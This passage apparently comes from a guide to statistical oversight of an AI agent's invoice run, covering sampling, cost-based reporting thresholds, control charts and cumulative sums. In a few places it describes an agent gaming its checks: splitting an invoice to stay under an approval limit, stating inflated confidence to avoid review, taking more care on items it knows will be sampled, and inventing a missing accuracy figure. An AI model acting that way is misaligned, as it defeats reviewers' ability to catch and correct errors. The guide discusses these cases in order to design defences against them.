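| Confidence cut-off | Accepted | Wrong | Result of step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 2 | 2.5% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 8 | 4.5% |
| 0.85 | 260 | 15 | 6.1% |

The company would use 0.90. The formula adds one imaginary error so a few correct fields can't justify a cut-off. With a 5% target, a cut-off needs at least 19 accepted fields to qualify, even if all are correct.

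The half of the data used to train the score has to stay separate from the half used to set its cut-off. When Gurram used the same data for both, with a complex score and a target error rate of 10%, an average of 12.7% of the accepted fields were wrong, and the error rate exceeded the target in 38 of 40 random divisions of the data.

Even with separate halves, the method limits errors only on average. Gurram applied it to 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from receipts, again with a target of 10%. It accepted 31.8% of the fields, with an average error rate of 9.6%, but the rate exceeded 10% in nearly half of the divisions. A company that sets its cut-off once could easily end up with an error rate above its target.

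A stricter version tests each cut-off by calculating how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were above the target. It accepted only 17.1% of fields, and the error rate exceeded the target in one of the 40 divisions. The test still treats the fields on a receipt as independent, although errors on the same receipt tend to occur together. When Gurram counted each receipt as one observation, the method accepted 6.0% of fields on average and none in 19 divisions.

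These shares are low because the data was difficult. Only 49% of the extracted fields were correct before screening. An agent that gets most invoices right leaves far fewer errors to screen out.

Gurram's accepted fields also had fewer errors than the target allowed. Three people rechecked 149 of them and found two wrong, or 1.3%. Gurram attributes this to automatic labels that were too strict, since 21% of the fields they marked as wrong were right. Correcting for that would lower a 10% error rate only to about 8%, so it can explain only part of the difference.

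A batch can also stay within its overall error limit while one group of items has a high error rate. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out that difficult questions can have an error rate far above the target while the average stays below it. On the invoice run, the agent reported eight foreign-currency invoices as done. If half of them were wrong, the overall error rate would rise by less than one percentage point. The company can set a separate cut-off for foreign-currency invoices if it has enough labelled examples of them.

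The method also offers no protection when a new supplier layout or a new version of the agent's model makes the labelled invoices a poor guide to the next run.

### Random sampling

Targeted checks depend on signs of trouble, so they miss errors that leave none. If the agent misreads a supplier's payment terms and sets every due date 30 days late, the amounts still add up, and a second model may misread the terms the same way. A random sample gives every invoice the same chance of selection, whatever is wrong with it. A clerk who compares each sampled invoice with its entry, field by field, can find errors that nobody expected.

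Suppose a clerk checks 60 of the 490 done invoices and finds nothing wrong. To see how many errors could remain, imagine that *D* of the 490 are wrong. The sample leaves out 430 invoices, so the chance that it misses the first wrong invoice is 430/490. If it does, 429 of the other 489 invoices are also outside the sample, so the chance that it misses the second one too is 429/489. Multiplying *D* such fractions gives the chance of a clean sample:

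430/490 × 429/489 × … = C(490 − *D*, 60) / C(490, 60)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The formula comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without putting anything back.

If a sample of 60 invoices contains no errors, the clerk can be 95% confident that at most 22 invoices are wrong. That confidence level rules out any number of errors that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The chance of a clean sample is 5.3% with 22 wrong invoices and 4.6% with 23.

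The rule of three gives nearly the same answer without a computer. If a sample of *n* contains no errors, the error rate *p* is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule's use in drug safety, where researchers need an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. For 60 invoices, the limit is 5%, or about 24 of the 490. That is slightly too high because the rule assumes an unlimited number of invoices, and the clerk has checked about an eighth of the 490.

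To rule out five or more errors, the clerk needs a sample large enough that it would miss all five less than 5% of the time. With a sample of 220, which leaves out 270 invoices, the chance is:

270/490 × 269/489 × 268/488 × 267/487 × 266/486 = 4.995%

With 219 it is 5.09%, so 220 is the smallest sample that works. At $4 per review, the costs rise quickly:

| Invoices checked, all correct | Cost | Errors still possible | By the rule of three |
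|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $120 | 45 | 49 |
| 60 | $240 | 22 | 24 |
| 120 | $480 | 10 | 12 |
| 220 | $880 | 4 | 6 |
| 466 | $1,864 | 0 | 3 |

The clerk would have to check nearly all 490 invoices to rule out even one error. If the sample of 60 contains one wrong invoice, the best estimate is that about eight of the 490 are wrong, but there could be as many as 35.

Unlike the formula for a flawless run, this calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent. It works even if all the errors are in lot 7, as long as the sample comes from the whole run. A clerk who instead checked all 50 items in one lot would learn much less about the other nine lots.

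The calculation assumes that the clerk spots every error. Veterinarians have the same problem when they use an imperfect test on part of a herd, and *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes how to adjust the hypergeometric formula for it. If the clerk overlooks one wrong invoice in five, a clean sample of 60 allows for up to 28 errors instead of 22.

Checking a sample of 60 is a poor way to repair a run, since the sample will contain only about an eighth of the wrong invoices. It is more useful for estimating the agent's error rate, especially as samples accumulate. Six monthly samples of 60 without an error would put that rate below about 0.8%, provided that neither the agent nor the mix of invoices has changed. The checked invoices also provide a fair set of labels for calibrating the detectors.

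### Sampling by value

A simple random sample is as likely to include a $90 invoice as a $40,000 one. If the company cares mainly about money, it can check every large invoice and sample the rest. Suppose 12 of the 490 invoices are above $15,000 and total $240,000. Checking them costs $48 and covers a quarter of the total value.

The clerk can't use the results for these 12 to estimate errors in the other 478. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US auditing standard, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100% of the items to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. Checking every large invoice covers all of one group, so the clerk still needs a random sample of the others and has to report that sample's results separately.

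Auditors can also build value into the sample itself. In monetary unit sampling, they sample individual dollars and check the invoices those dollars belong to. The 490 done invoices are worth $946,820, so a sample of 60 takes one dollar in every $15,780:

1. Software picks a random starting point between $1 and $15,780.
2. It goes down the list of invoices, keeping a running total of their amounts.
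3. It selects the invoice in which the total reaches the starting point, and then another each time the total grows by a further $15,780.

A $90 invoice has about a 0.6% chance of being selected, and a $2,000 invoice about 13%. Any invoice of $15,780 or more is certain to be selected. If all the selected invoices are right, the rule of three, applied to dollars, gives 95% confidence that the entries are too high by less than about 5% of the total, or $47,000.

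HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a help page for audit software, recommends the method when fewer than about 5% of items are wrong and amounts are more likely to be too high than too low. The second condition matters because an entry that is too low is less likely to be in the sample. If the agent posted a $14,500 invoice as $1,450, the invoice's chance of selection would fall from 92% to 9%. The company can avoid this by sampling from the amounts in the manifest, if those came from a source other than the agent.

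Both approaches are in current use. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), the US government's guide for its auditors, includes worked examples of monetary unit sampling and of attribute sampling, which counts items as right or wrong. GAO revised these examples in June 2026.

### Who chooses the sample

The agent must not choose which invoices the clerk checks. The calculations above hold only if every invoice had a known chance of selection, and an agent that picks 60 examples of its work may favour the ones it handled most easily. The agent also shouldn't know the selection in advance, because it could take more care over those invoices.

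People are not much better at choosing at random. A clerk who picks invoices from the list may avoid long ones or those from suppliers who are hard to reach. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, by the UK's audit regulator, the FRC, notes that the choice of sampling approach can significantly affect how representative a sample is.

Ordinary software should therefore draw the sample with a random number generator, after the agent has finished and can no longer change its entries. If the clerk can't check a selected invoice, for example because the document is missing, that invoice should count as wrong. Replacing it with another would remove the kind of invoice most likely to hide a problem.

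## Setting the threshold for reporting a single item

The company can use checks and calibration to estimate the probability that each of the 490 invoices marked done is wrong. Hardly any of those probabilities will be zero, so the company has to decide how high one must be before a clerk looks at the invoice. Accountants faced much the same choice with cost variances, and many used a round number as the threshold.

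### Percentages and money limits

The simplest threshold is a fixed percentage of the expected amount, often 10%, as in the Jerry's Ice Cream example. Koehler (1967), in *An Evaluation of Conventional and Statistical Methods of Accounting Variance Control*, found the 10% rule in a form that the US National Association of Accountants suggested in 1952. The form's first entry under "reason for variance" was "No reason, variance less than 10 per cent."

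Suppose the company compares each invoice with its purchase order. Under a 10% rule, it would hear about a $90 order billed at $100 but not a $41,000 order billed at $45,000. A $500 limit has the opposite weakness. The company would hear about a 2% overcharge on the $41,000 order but not about a $90 order billed at $450.

Many organisations combine the two. A floor keeps out differences that are large only as a percentage, and a ceiling brings in differences that are small only as a percentage:

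| Ordered | Billed | Difference | 10% rule | $500 limit | 10% with a $50 floor and a $1,000 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $105 | $15 (17%) | Report | No report | No report |
| $2,000 | $2,300 | $300 (15%) | Report | No report | Report |
| $41,000 | $43,000 | $2,000 (5%) | No report | Report | Report |

When a threshold combines a percentage with a fixed amount, its wording determines which of the two applies. *A Study of the Establishment of Cost and Schedule Variance Thresholds* (Hoang and Quick, 1993) describes a US Air Force office that used 10% or $50,000, "whichever is greater". On a $5 million piece of work, that rule lets a $400,000 overrun pass without an explanation. Under "whichever is less", any overrun above $50,000 on the same work would need one.

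None of these limits accounts for how much an amount normally varies. Koehler repeats a textbook example in which two budgets are each overspent by $10,000. One is a $10,000 budget for snow removal, where a bad winter could explain the whole difference and an investigation would save nothing. The other is a $100,000 budget for fire insurance, where the overspend is only 10%. But insurance doesn't depend on the weather, so it may be the one to investigate.

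### Multiples of a standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far amounts typically lie from their average. Suppose the company's electricity bills average $2,000 with a standard deviation of $400, and its rent averages $2,000 with a standard deviation of $5. A bill for $2,300 is 15% above average in both cases, but that is 0.75 standard deviations for electricity and 60 for rent. A rule that reports anything more than two standard deviations from the average would report only the rent.

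If correct amounts follow a normal distribution, about 4.6% of them fall outside two standard deviations and 0.3% outside three. In a run of 500 correct invoices, a limit of two standard deviations would produce about 23 false alarms, and a limit of three would produce one or two. Gribbin (1989), in *Analysis of the Distribution Properties of Cost Variances*, notes that most such rules assume a normal distribution, although several researchers have questioned this assumption. Amounts from a supplier that sends many small bills and an occasional huge one don't follow a normal distribution. A new supplier has no history, so the company can't calculate a standard deviation.

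The limit also determines how many real problems go unreported. Koehler gives the example of an invented butchery in which cutting up a cow takes 245 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of about 8. Limits of 230 and 260 minutes give false alarms on 5% of normal jobs. If a fault raises the average to 260 minutes, half of the affected jobs still fall within the limits. Widening the limits to 225 and 265 cuts false alarms to 1%, but 73% of the affected jobs then fall within them.

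Choosing between those limits requires knowing what a false alarm and a missed fault each cost. *Rules for Investigating Cost Variances* criticizes the quality-control methods other writers had proposed for not explicitly considering the cost of investigating or the benefit of correcting the cause of a variance.

Limits on amounts, whether set as a percentage or in standard deviations, also miss cases where the agent posts the right amount to the wrong supplier, because the difference from the expected amount is zero. A rule based on the probability of error can cover this kind of mistake too.

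### Weighing the cost of looking against the loss

Bierman, Fouraker and Jaedicke (1961), in *A use of probability and statistics in performance evaluation*, brought costs into the decision. Their rule uses three quantities:

- *p*, the probability that nothing is wrong
- *C*, the cost of looking
- *L*, the loss that the company avoids if something is wrong and somebody finds it

A manager who looks spends *C*, whatever the result. A manager who doesn't look takes a risk of 1 − *p* that something is wrong, in which case the company loses *L*. On average, not looking therefore costs (1 − *p*)*L*. The manager should look when that is more than the cost of looking:

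*C* < (1 − *p*)*L*

In an example from Bierman that Koehler reproduces, a company budgets $10,000 a year for an expense and spends $13,000. The standard deviation is $6,000, so the overspend is only half a standard deviation, and a manager using a two-standard-deviation rule would ignore it. But an investigation costs $40, and a fault that continued for four years would cost about $9,000 in today's money. Bierman puts *p*, the probability that there is no fault, at 0.62. Not investigating therefore costs 0.38 × $9,000 = $3,420 on average, so the manager should investigate.

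The rule is sound, but 0.62 is the wrong value for *p*. It comes from the normal curve and means that 62% of overspends due to chance would be at least this large. Koehler illustrates the error with a company where nothing ever goes wrong. Every overspend there is due to chance, so *p* is always 1, but the curve would still give 0.62 for this one. *p* should instead be estimated from past investigations, as the share of overspends of this size where nothing was found to be wrong. For an agent's invoices, a calibrated suspicion score provides the same information.

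### Applying the rule to invoices

For items in a batch, it is easier to work with the probability of error, *r*, which is 1 − *p*. The rule also needs *d*, the chance that a review catches an error if there is one. A review then saves *rdL* on average and costs *C*, so the company should report an item when:

*r* > *C*/(*dL*)

If a review costs $4 and an undetected error costs $80, the threshold is 4/80 = 5% when the clerk catches every error. If the clerk misses one error in five, *d* is 0.8 and the threshold rises to 4/(0.8 × 80) = 6.25%, because each review saves less money on average.

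The 1,000 checked invoices used earlier to illustrate calibration show the effect of this threshold. With *d* at 0.8, the figures for each group are:

| Suspicion score | Probability of error | Invoices | Cost of reviewing all | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 60% | 30 | $120 | $1,152 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 20% | 70 | $280 | $896 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5% | 200 | $800 | $640 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 1% | 700 | $2,800 | $448 |

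Reporting only the first two groups costs the company $400 and avoids $2,048 in losses, while reporting all 1,000 invoices costs $4,000 and avoids $3,136. The 17 errors in the lower groups are not worth finding one by one at this price, but the company can still estimate how common they are from a random sample.

An item needs a lower threshold when a mistake on it would cost more. Suppose the agent had chosen one of the two accounts for the $41,000 invoice instead of setting it aside, and that a wrong choice would cost $2,000. With a perfect reviewer and a $4 review, the threshold is 4/2,000 = 0.2%. A clerk should look even if the agent's choice was 99% likely to be right, because the remaining 1% chance of losing $2,000 costs $20 on average, compared with 80 cents for the same chance of error on an ordinary invoice.

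The $2,000 is much less than the invoice amount because *L* covers only the loss that a review would prevent. If the money went to the wrong supplier, the company would probably recover most of it, but it would have to make some phone calls, pay a late fee and deal with about a month of strained relations with the right supplier.

Companies can often estimate both costs from their own records. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, calculates the cost of a review by multiplying review time by the reviewers' hourly pay. It estimates the cost of a missed error from the business the company would lose when customers leave. An accounts department could instead look up what it spent correcting last year's wrong payments.

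Reviewers can also make mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers an agent that can hand a task to a more capable one, which gets it right with probability *q*. Handing over lowers the chance of error from *r* to 1 − *q*, so it is worthwhile when *r* is more than (1 − *q*) + *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of handing over and *L* is the loss from an error. If a clerk who processes an invoice from scratch gets it right 98% of the time and *C*/*L* is 5%, the threshold is 2% + 5% = 7%.

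*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that sending a group of items to a reviewer improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those items. If the agent gets 99% of routine invoices right, having a less accurate clerk redo them would add more errors than it fixed.

### When reviewers are short of time

The $4 is the clerk's pay for the time a review takes. Koehler points out that a salaried investigator is paid the same however many cases he looks into, so the true cost of an investigation is the value of the other work he could have done.

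Suppose the clerk has time for only 50 of the 1,000 invoices and reviews the 30 riskiest and 20 from the next group. To add another invoice, the clerk has to drop one of those 20, and reviewing that one would have saved 0.2 × 0.8 × $80 = $12.80 on average. The effective cost of a review is therefore $12.80, and the threshold rises from 6.25% to 20%. When the clerk has little else to do, the effective cost falls below $4, and the threshold should fall too.

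Adding reviewers has diminishing returns. In the example, each of the first 30 reviews saves $38.40, each of the next 70 saves $12.80, and each of the next 200 saves $3.20. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that returns diminish when reviews are done in the best order.

If losses vary, the clerk should review invoices in order of average saving per minute rather than probability of error. For a clerk who catches four errors in five, reviewing an invoice with a 1% chance of a $2,000 loss saves $16 on average. That invoice should come before an ordinary one with a 20% chance of error, which saves $12.80. But if it takes twice as long to review, the clerk could save $25.60 by reviewing two ordinary invoices in the same time, so those should come first.

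Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested how much the order of review matters. They took 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and assumed that a reviewer could check 144. When they ranked the answers by estimated risk alone, about 142 of the top 144 were wrong, and the evidence could directly correct about 43 of those. When they also allowed for how easily the evidence could correct an error and how serious the error was, all of the top 144 were wrong, and the evidence could directly correct about 102.

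The second list left out every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, because that kind of error was hard to repair, and more of the serious errors went unreviewed. Park and colleagues assigned ease of repair by type of error and used software to determine what counted as repaired, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would repair the errors. They also gave no credit for withholding a wrong answer. A clerk who can't correct an invoice can still stop the payment, so a company that ranks its invoices by ease of repair should also count the ability to stop payment.

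### When the loss is uncertain

Nobody knows *L* exactly, and halving the estimate doubles the threshold. The estimate should be the average loss, which can be far from the typical loss. If 99 errors out of 100 cost $30 and the other costs $5,030, the average is $80. A company that used the typical $30 would set its threshold at 13.3% instead of 5% and let more of the expensive errors through.

For the same reason, the company should calculate the threshold from the average loss rather than average the possible thresholds. If *L* is equally likely to be $40 or $160, the average loss is $100, so the right threshold is 4%. Averaging the thresholds for the two losses, 10% and 2.5%, would give 6.25%.

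A rough estimate of *L* is often good enough. With *d* at 0.8, the company would report the same two groups in the table for any *L* between $25 and $100. It needs a better estimate only if the true value might lie outside that range. If it can tell in advance which errors would be expensive, for example because the invoice is large, it should use a separate *L* for those items.

### Whether the agent can apply the threshold itself

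A company could tell the agent the costs and let it decide what to report. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, then choose whether to act on the prediction or ask a person. They usually told the model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for similar cases.

The models had very different thresholds. GPT-5-mini requested help half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. On the fitted trend, two other models would still have requested help more than half the time at 100% stated accuracy. Model size and family didn't predict the threshold. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons.

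If a wrong action costs four times as much as asking, a model should ask whenever its accuracy is below 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju scored how often the models followed that rule:

| | No costs given | Told the cost ratio | Told the ratio and given more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked cost calculations raised its score to almost perfect, including on a kind of decision that was not in the training data. But when the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

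These are small or older models, and newer ones may do better. But comparing *r* with *C*/(*dL*) is simple arithmetic that ordinary software does reliably. The agent is more useful for supplying evidence, such as a note that two supplier accounts match.

### Items to report whatever their score

The cost rule needs a probability and a loss. For some items, the company has no good estimate of one or the other, and a person should see those items regardless of their scores.

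Irreversible actions belong in this group. A clerk can correct an entry in the books, but may not be able to recover a bank transfer or a deleted file. A report at the end of the run would come too late, so the agent should pause that item and wait for approval before acting.

A person should also check any change in a supplier's bank details. A fraudster can copy a genuine invoice and alter only the account number. Checks designed to find reading errors will give this invoice a low suspicion score, because the print is sharp, the amounts add up and a second model reads the same number. The company could lose the whole payment. Software can compare the bank details with the supplier's record and report any change. The clerk can then call the supplier on the number already on file, not the one on the invoice.

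Sometimes the instructions don't cover a choice the agent has to make. Suppose it has to post 16 foreign invoices in dollars, but nobody has told it whether to use the exchange rate on the invoice date or the delivery date. A probability of error means little here, because there is no agreed answer. The agent should ask the manager one question covering all 16 invoices. The answer will also apply to next month's invoices, so asking is worth more than the loss on any one invoice would suggest.

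The list of mandatory exceptions has to stay short. If it covers half the run, the clerk is back to reading almost everything and will probably give the important items less attention.

### Surprisingly good results

Taylor wanted good exceptions reported as well as bad ones, but LibreTexts notes that some companies look only at unfavourable variances that are growing.

On an invoice run, ignoring good results would be a mistake because many errors look like savings. If the agent posts a $14,500 invoice as $1,450, the company's expenses look $13,050 lower than they are. A bill well below the purchase order may mean the supplier delivered only part of the order. Unexplained differences can also be a sign of fraud. According to LibreTexts, the head of fraud investigation at Dow Chemical treated gaps between budgeted and actual costs as a warning.

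The cost rule applies to amounts both above and below what was expected, but the losses may differ. An entry that is too high can lead to an overpayment that the supplier doesn't mention, while a supplier will usually complain about an underpayment. The company may therefore need a higher probability of error before it reports a low amount. Checking a low amount is also useful when the saving is genuine, because if the supplier has cut its prices, the company can update the expected amount so that the next correct invoice doesn't appear as an exception.

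### How organisations set their thresholds

Few organisations seem to have calculated their thresholds. Hoang and Quick studied how limits were set on large US defence contracts, where contractors had to explain any cost or schedule variance above an agreed size. They interviewed six people with experience of setting these limits and read nine contractors' manuals. None of the six knew of any formal method. They relied on their own judgement or copied the limits from an earlier contract, and one recalled agreeing a set of limits on the back of his business card. One manual of more than 300 pages had four pages on variance analysis, which did not explain how to choose a threshold.

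Six interviews are a small sample, but in an earlier survey contractors complained about the limits. In 1984, the consulting firm Arthur D. Little surveyed 12 defence contractors and 12 government programme offices. According to Hoang and Quick's summary, the contractors found the thresholds too strict and said that writing explanations left them little time for the contract itself. The officials were less concerned about the thresholds than about getting timely reports with good analysis, and they generally found the analysis poor. The two complaints may be connected, since contractors who must explain too many variances have less time to explain each one well.

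An agent can explain 200 variances for very little money and won't complain about a strict threshold, so the burden moves from the writer to the reader. The supervisor therefore has to count reading time as part of *C*, or the threshold will be too low.

One Army programme in Hoang and Quick's interviews limited the reading by considering only the ten largest variances and asking for an explanation of those above 10%. The contract let the government change the limits if it was getting too many reports or too few. A fixed number keeps the workload steady, but in a bad month it hides any problems beyond the tenth. A company that uses such a cap should at least report how many items above the threshold it left out.

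### Koehler's test of the 10% rule

Koehler compared the common 10% cut-off with six statistical methods. He invented a record of 50 meat cutters who each butchered 20 cows, and gave each of the 1,000 jobs a time and a cause. In 600 jobs, the time varied only by chance. The other 400 had an identifiable cause, such as dull knives, illness or an improvement in skill.

Koehler then calculated the limits that each method set under four inspection plans, once for unusually slow jobs and once for unusually fast ones. He compared methods by weighing the cost of the extra investigations under the tighter limit against the savings from finding problems sooner. The 10% rule came last in six of the eight comparisons. In one of them, switching from the 10% rule to the next-worst method added $836 in investigation costs and saved $20,364. Koehler's own method, which minimises the expected cost of both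 false alarms and missed problems, came first or tied for first in five comparisons and second or tied for second in the other three.

The 10% rule did badly because it allowed a job to take up to 270 minutes before anyone looked, while most of the statistical limits for slow jobs were between 246 and 261. It would have done even worse on a monthly summary. The average of all 1,000 jobs was 251 minutes, less than 3% above the standard, although 40% of the jobs had an identifiable cause.

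The test favours the statistical methods, since Koehler invented the data and the methods could use complete information about it. He acknowledges that an accountant might happen to pick a percentage that works as well as the best method. In this example, a 6% rule would have put the upper limit at about 260 minutes. The test is therefore better evidence against using 10% for everything than against percentages in general. In a simulation by Magee that Gribbin describes, a simple two-standard-deviation rule also did nearly as well as the most sophisticated method.

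An obvious objection to the cost rule is that its inputs are guesses, which a formula can make look precise. A company may have only a vague idea of what an error costs or how many errors its clerk overlooks. Koehler replies that these costs and probabilities exist whether or not anyone writes them down. An accountant who picks a cut-off by experience has made assumptions about them without knowing what those assumptions are.

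Staff can easily work out what a round-number threshold assumes. If the company reports every invoice with at least a 10% chance of error and a review costs $4, it is implicitly assuming that reviewing an incorrect invoice saves $40 on average. Staff can compare that $40 with what past errors actually cost, but they have no similar way to check the 10% on its own.

### When people or agents work around a threshold

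A threshold that people know about can change their behaviour. If the company reviews every invoice above $5,000, a supplier can avoid review by billing $9,000 of work as two invoices of $4,500, and an employee who wants to avoid questions can ask the supplier to do this. The usual remedy is to apply the limit to each supplier's monthly total as well as to single invoices. The company can also look for a cluster of invoices just below the limit. If it normally receives about as many invoices between $4,500 and $5,000 as between $5,000 and $5,500, but one year receives 40 in the lower range and 5 in the higher, it should find out why.

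An agent could have the same effect without planning to deceive. Suppose it reports an item when its confidence is below 95%, and its developers keep revising its instructions to reduce the number of exceptions. They may end up with a version that works no better but states 96% confidence where the old one stated 94%. An agent that can't post an invoice above an approval limit might also split it into two entries to finish the task.

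Hiding the cut-off from the agent would make this harder, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's models made better decisions when given the costs. The company can avoid the conflict by having the agent record its evidence while separate software calculates the probability of error and applies the cut-off. If invoices just below the cut-off are wrong more often than their scores predict, the scores need recalibrating.

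Reviewing a random sample of the unreported invoices also protects the company when everyone knows the threshold, because an invoice below it might still be picked.

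## Deciding when a pattern of failures should stop the run

A rule applied to each invoice separately can miss a fault that slightly affects them all. Suppose a new version of the agent's model raises the chance of a wrong entry from 1% to 4% on every invoice. With a reporting threshold of 5%, the software reports none of them. A run of 500 will now contain about 20 wrong entries instead of 5, and the extra errors will cost the company $1,200. The fault shows up only in counts over many invoices, and the company saves more by acting on those counts before the run ends.

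### Whether three failures in lot 7 mean anything

Lot 7 had three exceptions, and the company expected one. If each invoice fails with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, the chance of exactly *k* failures in a lot of 50 is:

C(50, *k*) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

This comes to 36.4% for no failures, 37.2% for one and 18.6% for two, which leaves 7.8% for three or more. That many failures would be fairly unusual in a lot chosen in advance, but the manager noticed lot 7 because it was the worst of ten. Even in a run with nothing wrong, the chance that at least one lot in ten has three or more failures is 1 − 0.922¹⁰, or 56%.

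A low count is also weak evidence that the failure rate has not risen. Even if the failure rate had doubled to 4%, about two lots in three would have fewer than three failures.

The causes of failures can show whether to stop the run when the count is inconclusive. The three failures in lot 7 have no obvious common cause. If one supplier's new layout had caused all three, a clerk would need to deal with it however few failures there were.

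### Control charts

A control chart applies one rule to every lot. It plots each lot's failure rate against fixed limits, which University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives as:

*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the normal failure rate and *n* is the lot size. The square root is sigma, the standard deviation of a lot's failure rate. For lots of 50 and a normal rate of 2%, sigma is 1.98 percentage points and the upper limit is 7.94%, or 3.97 failures per lot. The chart signals at four failures, so lot 7 passes.

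The method comes from the physicist Walter Shewhart. *The Investigation of Cost Variances Modeled as a Partially Observable Markov Process* (Largay, 1978) reports that Shewhart justified three sigma by his experience that it gave a reasonable balance between unnecessary investigations and undiscovered trouble. On a normal curve, 0.135% of sound results lie above the upper limit. Counts in small lots don't follow that curve closely, and 1.8% of sound lots have four or more failures, about 13 times the normal-curve rate. A sound run of ten lots therefore has a 16% chance of at least one false alarm.

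The lower limit is below zero, so this chart can't flag lots with unusually few failures. A single lot without failures is not unusual, but five in a row would happen only 0.6% of the time. Software should report such a streak in case the agent has stopped running a check.

The limits also have to change with the size of the lot. *The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026) plots average blood-sugar readings from a clinic for children with diabetes. Few children visited in April 2020 because of the Covid-19 lockdown. That month's average was above the limit on a chart that ignored the number of patients, but within the limits on a chart that adjusted for it.

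### Cumulative sums

Control charts of this kind are relatively insensitive to small or gradual changes, as Anhøj and colleagues point out, because they judge each lot separately. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one lot to the next. After each lot, the software calculates:

new sum = old sum + failures − 1.5, or zero if the result is negative

The 1.5 is halfway between the one failure expected in a normal lot and the two expected if the failure rate doubles. Normal lots pull the sum back to zero, while a run of slightly bad lots pushes it up. Here the company treats a sum of 3 or more as an alarm. The table shows invented figures for this month's run and the next:

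| Lot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This month: failures | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| This month: sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next month: failures | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Next month: sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 5.5 |

This month, neither method raises an alarm. Next month, no lot reaches four failures, so the control chart raises no alarm. The cumulative sum raises one after lot 8, in time to hold back the last 100 invoices. It was last at zero after lot 5, so the problem probably began around lot 6, and a clerk can start checking there.

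With these settings, the cumulative sum gives a false alarm in about 15% of sound runs, slightly less often than the control chart. If the failure rate is 4% from the start, the cumulative sum raises an alarm within ten lots 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the chart. The difference can be larger with other data. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) used escalator maintenance records, and a cumulative sum passed even a very cautious limit by the 16th observation, while a Shewhart chart with a much looser limit never signalled.

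Software can also update the sum after every invoice, so the agent can pause in the middle of a lot. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes this version, which hospitals use to monitor surgeons. If *p*₀ is the normal failure rate and *p*₁ is the rate to detect, each failure adds ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) and each success adds ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)). With *p*₀ at 2% and *p*₁ at 4%, a failure adds 0.693 and a success subtracts 0.021, so about 34 successes offset one failure.

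Small increases in rare failures still take a long time to detect. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a chart used to track newborns with low scores on a standard health check. Among first-time mothers, the chart would need 710 births on average to detect a rise from 0.6% to 0.9%, and would give a false alarm every 1,730 births. A run of 500 invoices could easily end before such a chart detected a similar rise.

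Cumulative sums can also monitor the steps of a single task. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained software on healthy runs to predict an agent's next step, then added up how far the real steps departed from the predictions. The alarms usually caught agents stuck in a loop, but the sum did not rise when an agent invented a figure. In a direct comparison, simple checks did better. They recomputed the agent's stated total from its tool results and confirmed that it had made every required call. These checks caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and gave false alarms in 17% of healthy runs. A company should therefore reconcile each lot before it relies on statistics.

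Reconciliation matters most when an agent quits early without raising an error. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested methods for diagnosing failed runs against a simple rule that always blames the last step. On runs where the agent had given up, the methods did no better than the rule.

### Updating the probability of a fault

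A control chart doesn't estimate the probability that something is wrong, and neither method accounts for the cost of an investigation. In 1969, the accounting researcher Thomas Dyckman proposed a rule that uses both the probability and the cost. Gribbin describes it as a response to Bierman and colleagues' cost rule, which left out what managers already knew about how often a process went wrong.

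Dyckman's rule assumes that a process is either sound or faulty. It starts with a probability for each and updates them with Bayes' theorem after every result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the run is faulty, and that invoices fail at a rate of 2% in a sound run and 10% in a faulty one. Exactly three failures occur in 6.1% of sound lots and 13.9% of faulty ones. After such a lot, the probability of a fault is:

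(0.05 × 0.139) / (0.05 × 0.139 + 0.95 × 0.061) = 10.7%

A second lot with three failures raises it to about 21.5%. Other counts change the initial 5% as follows:

| Failures in a lot of 50 | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
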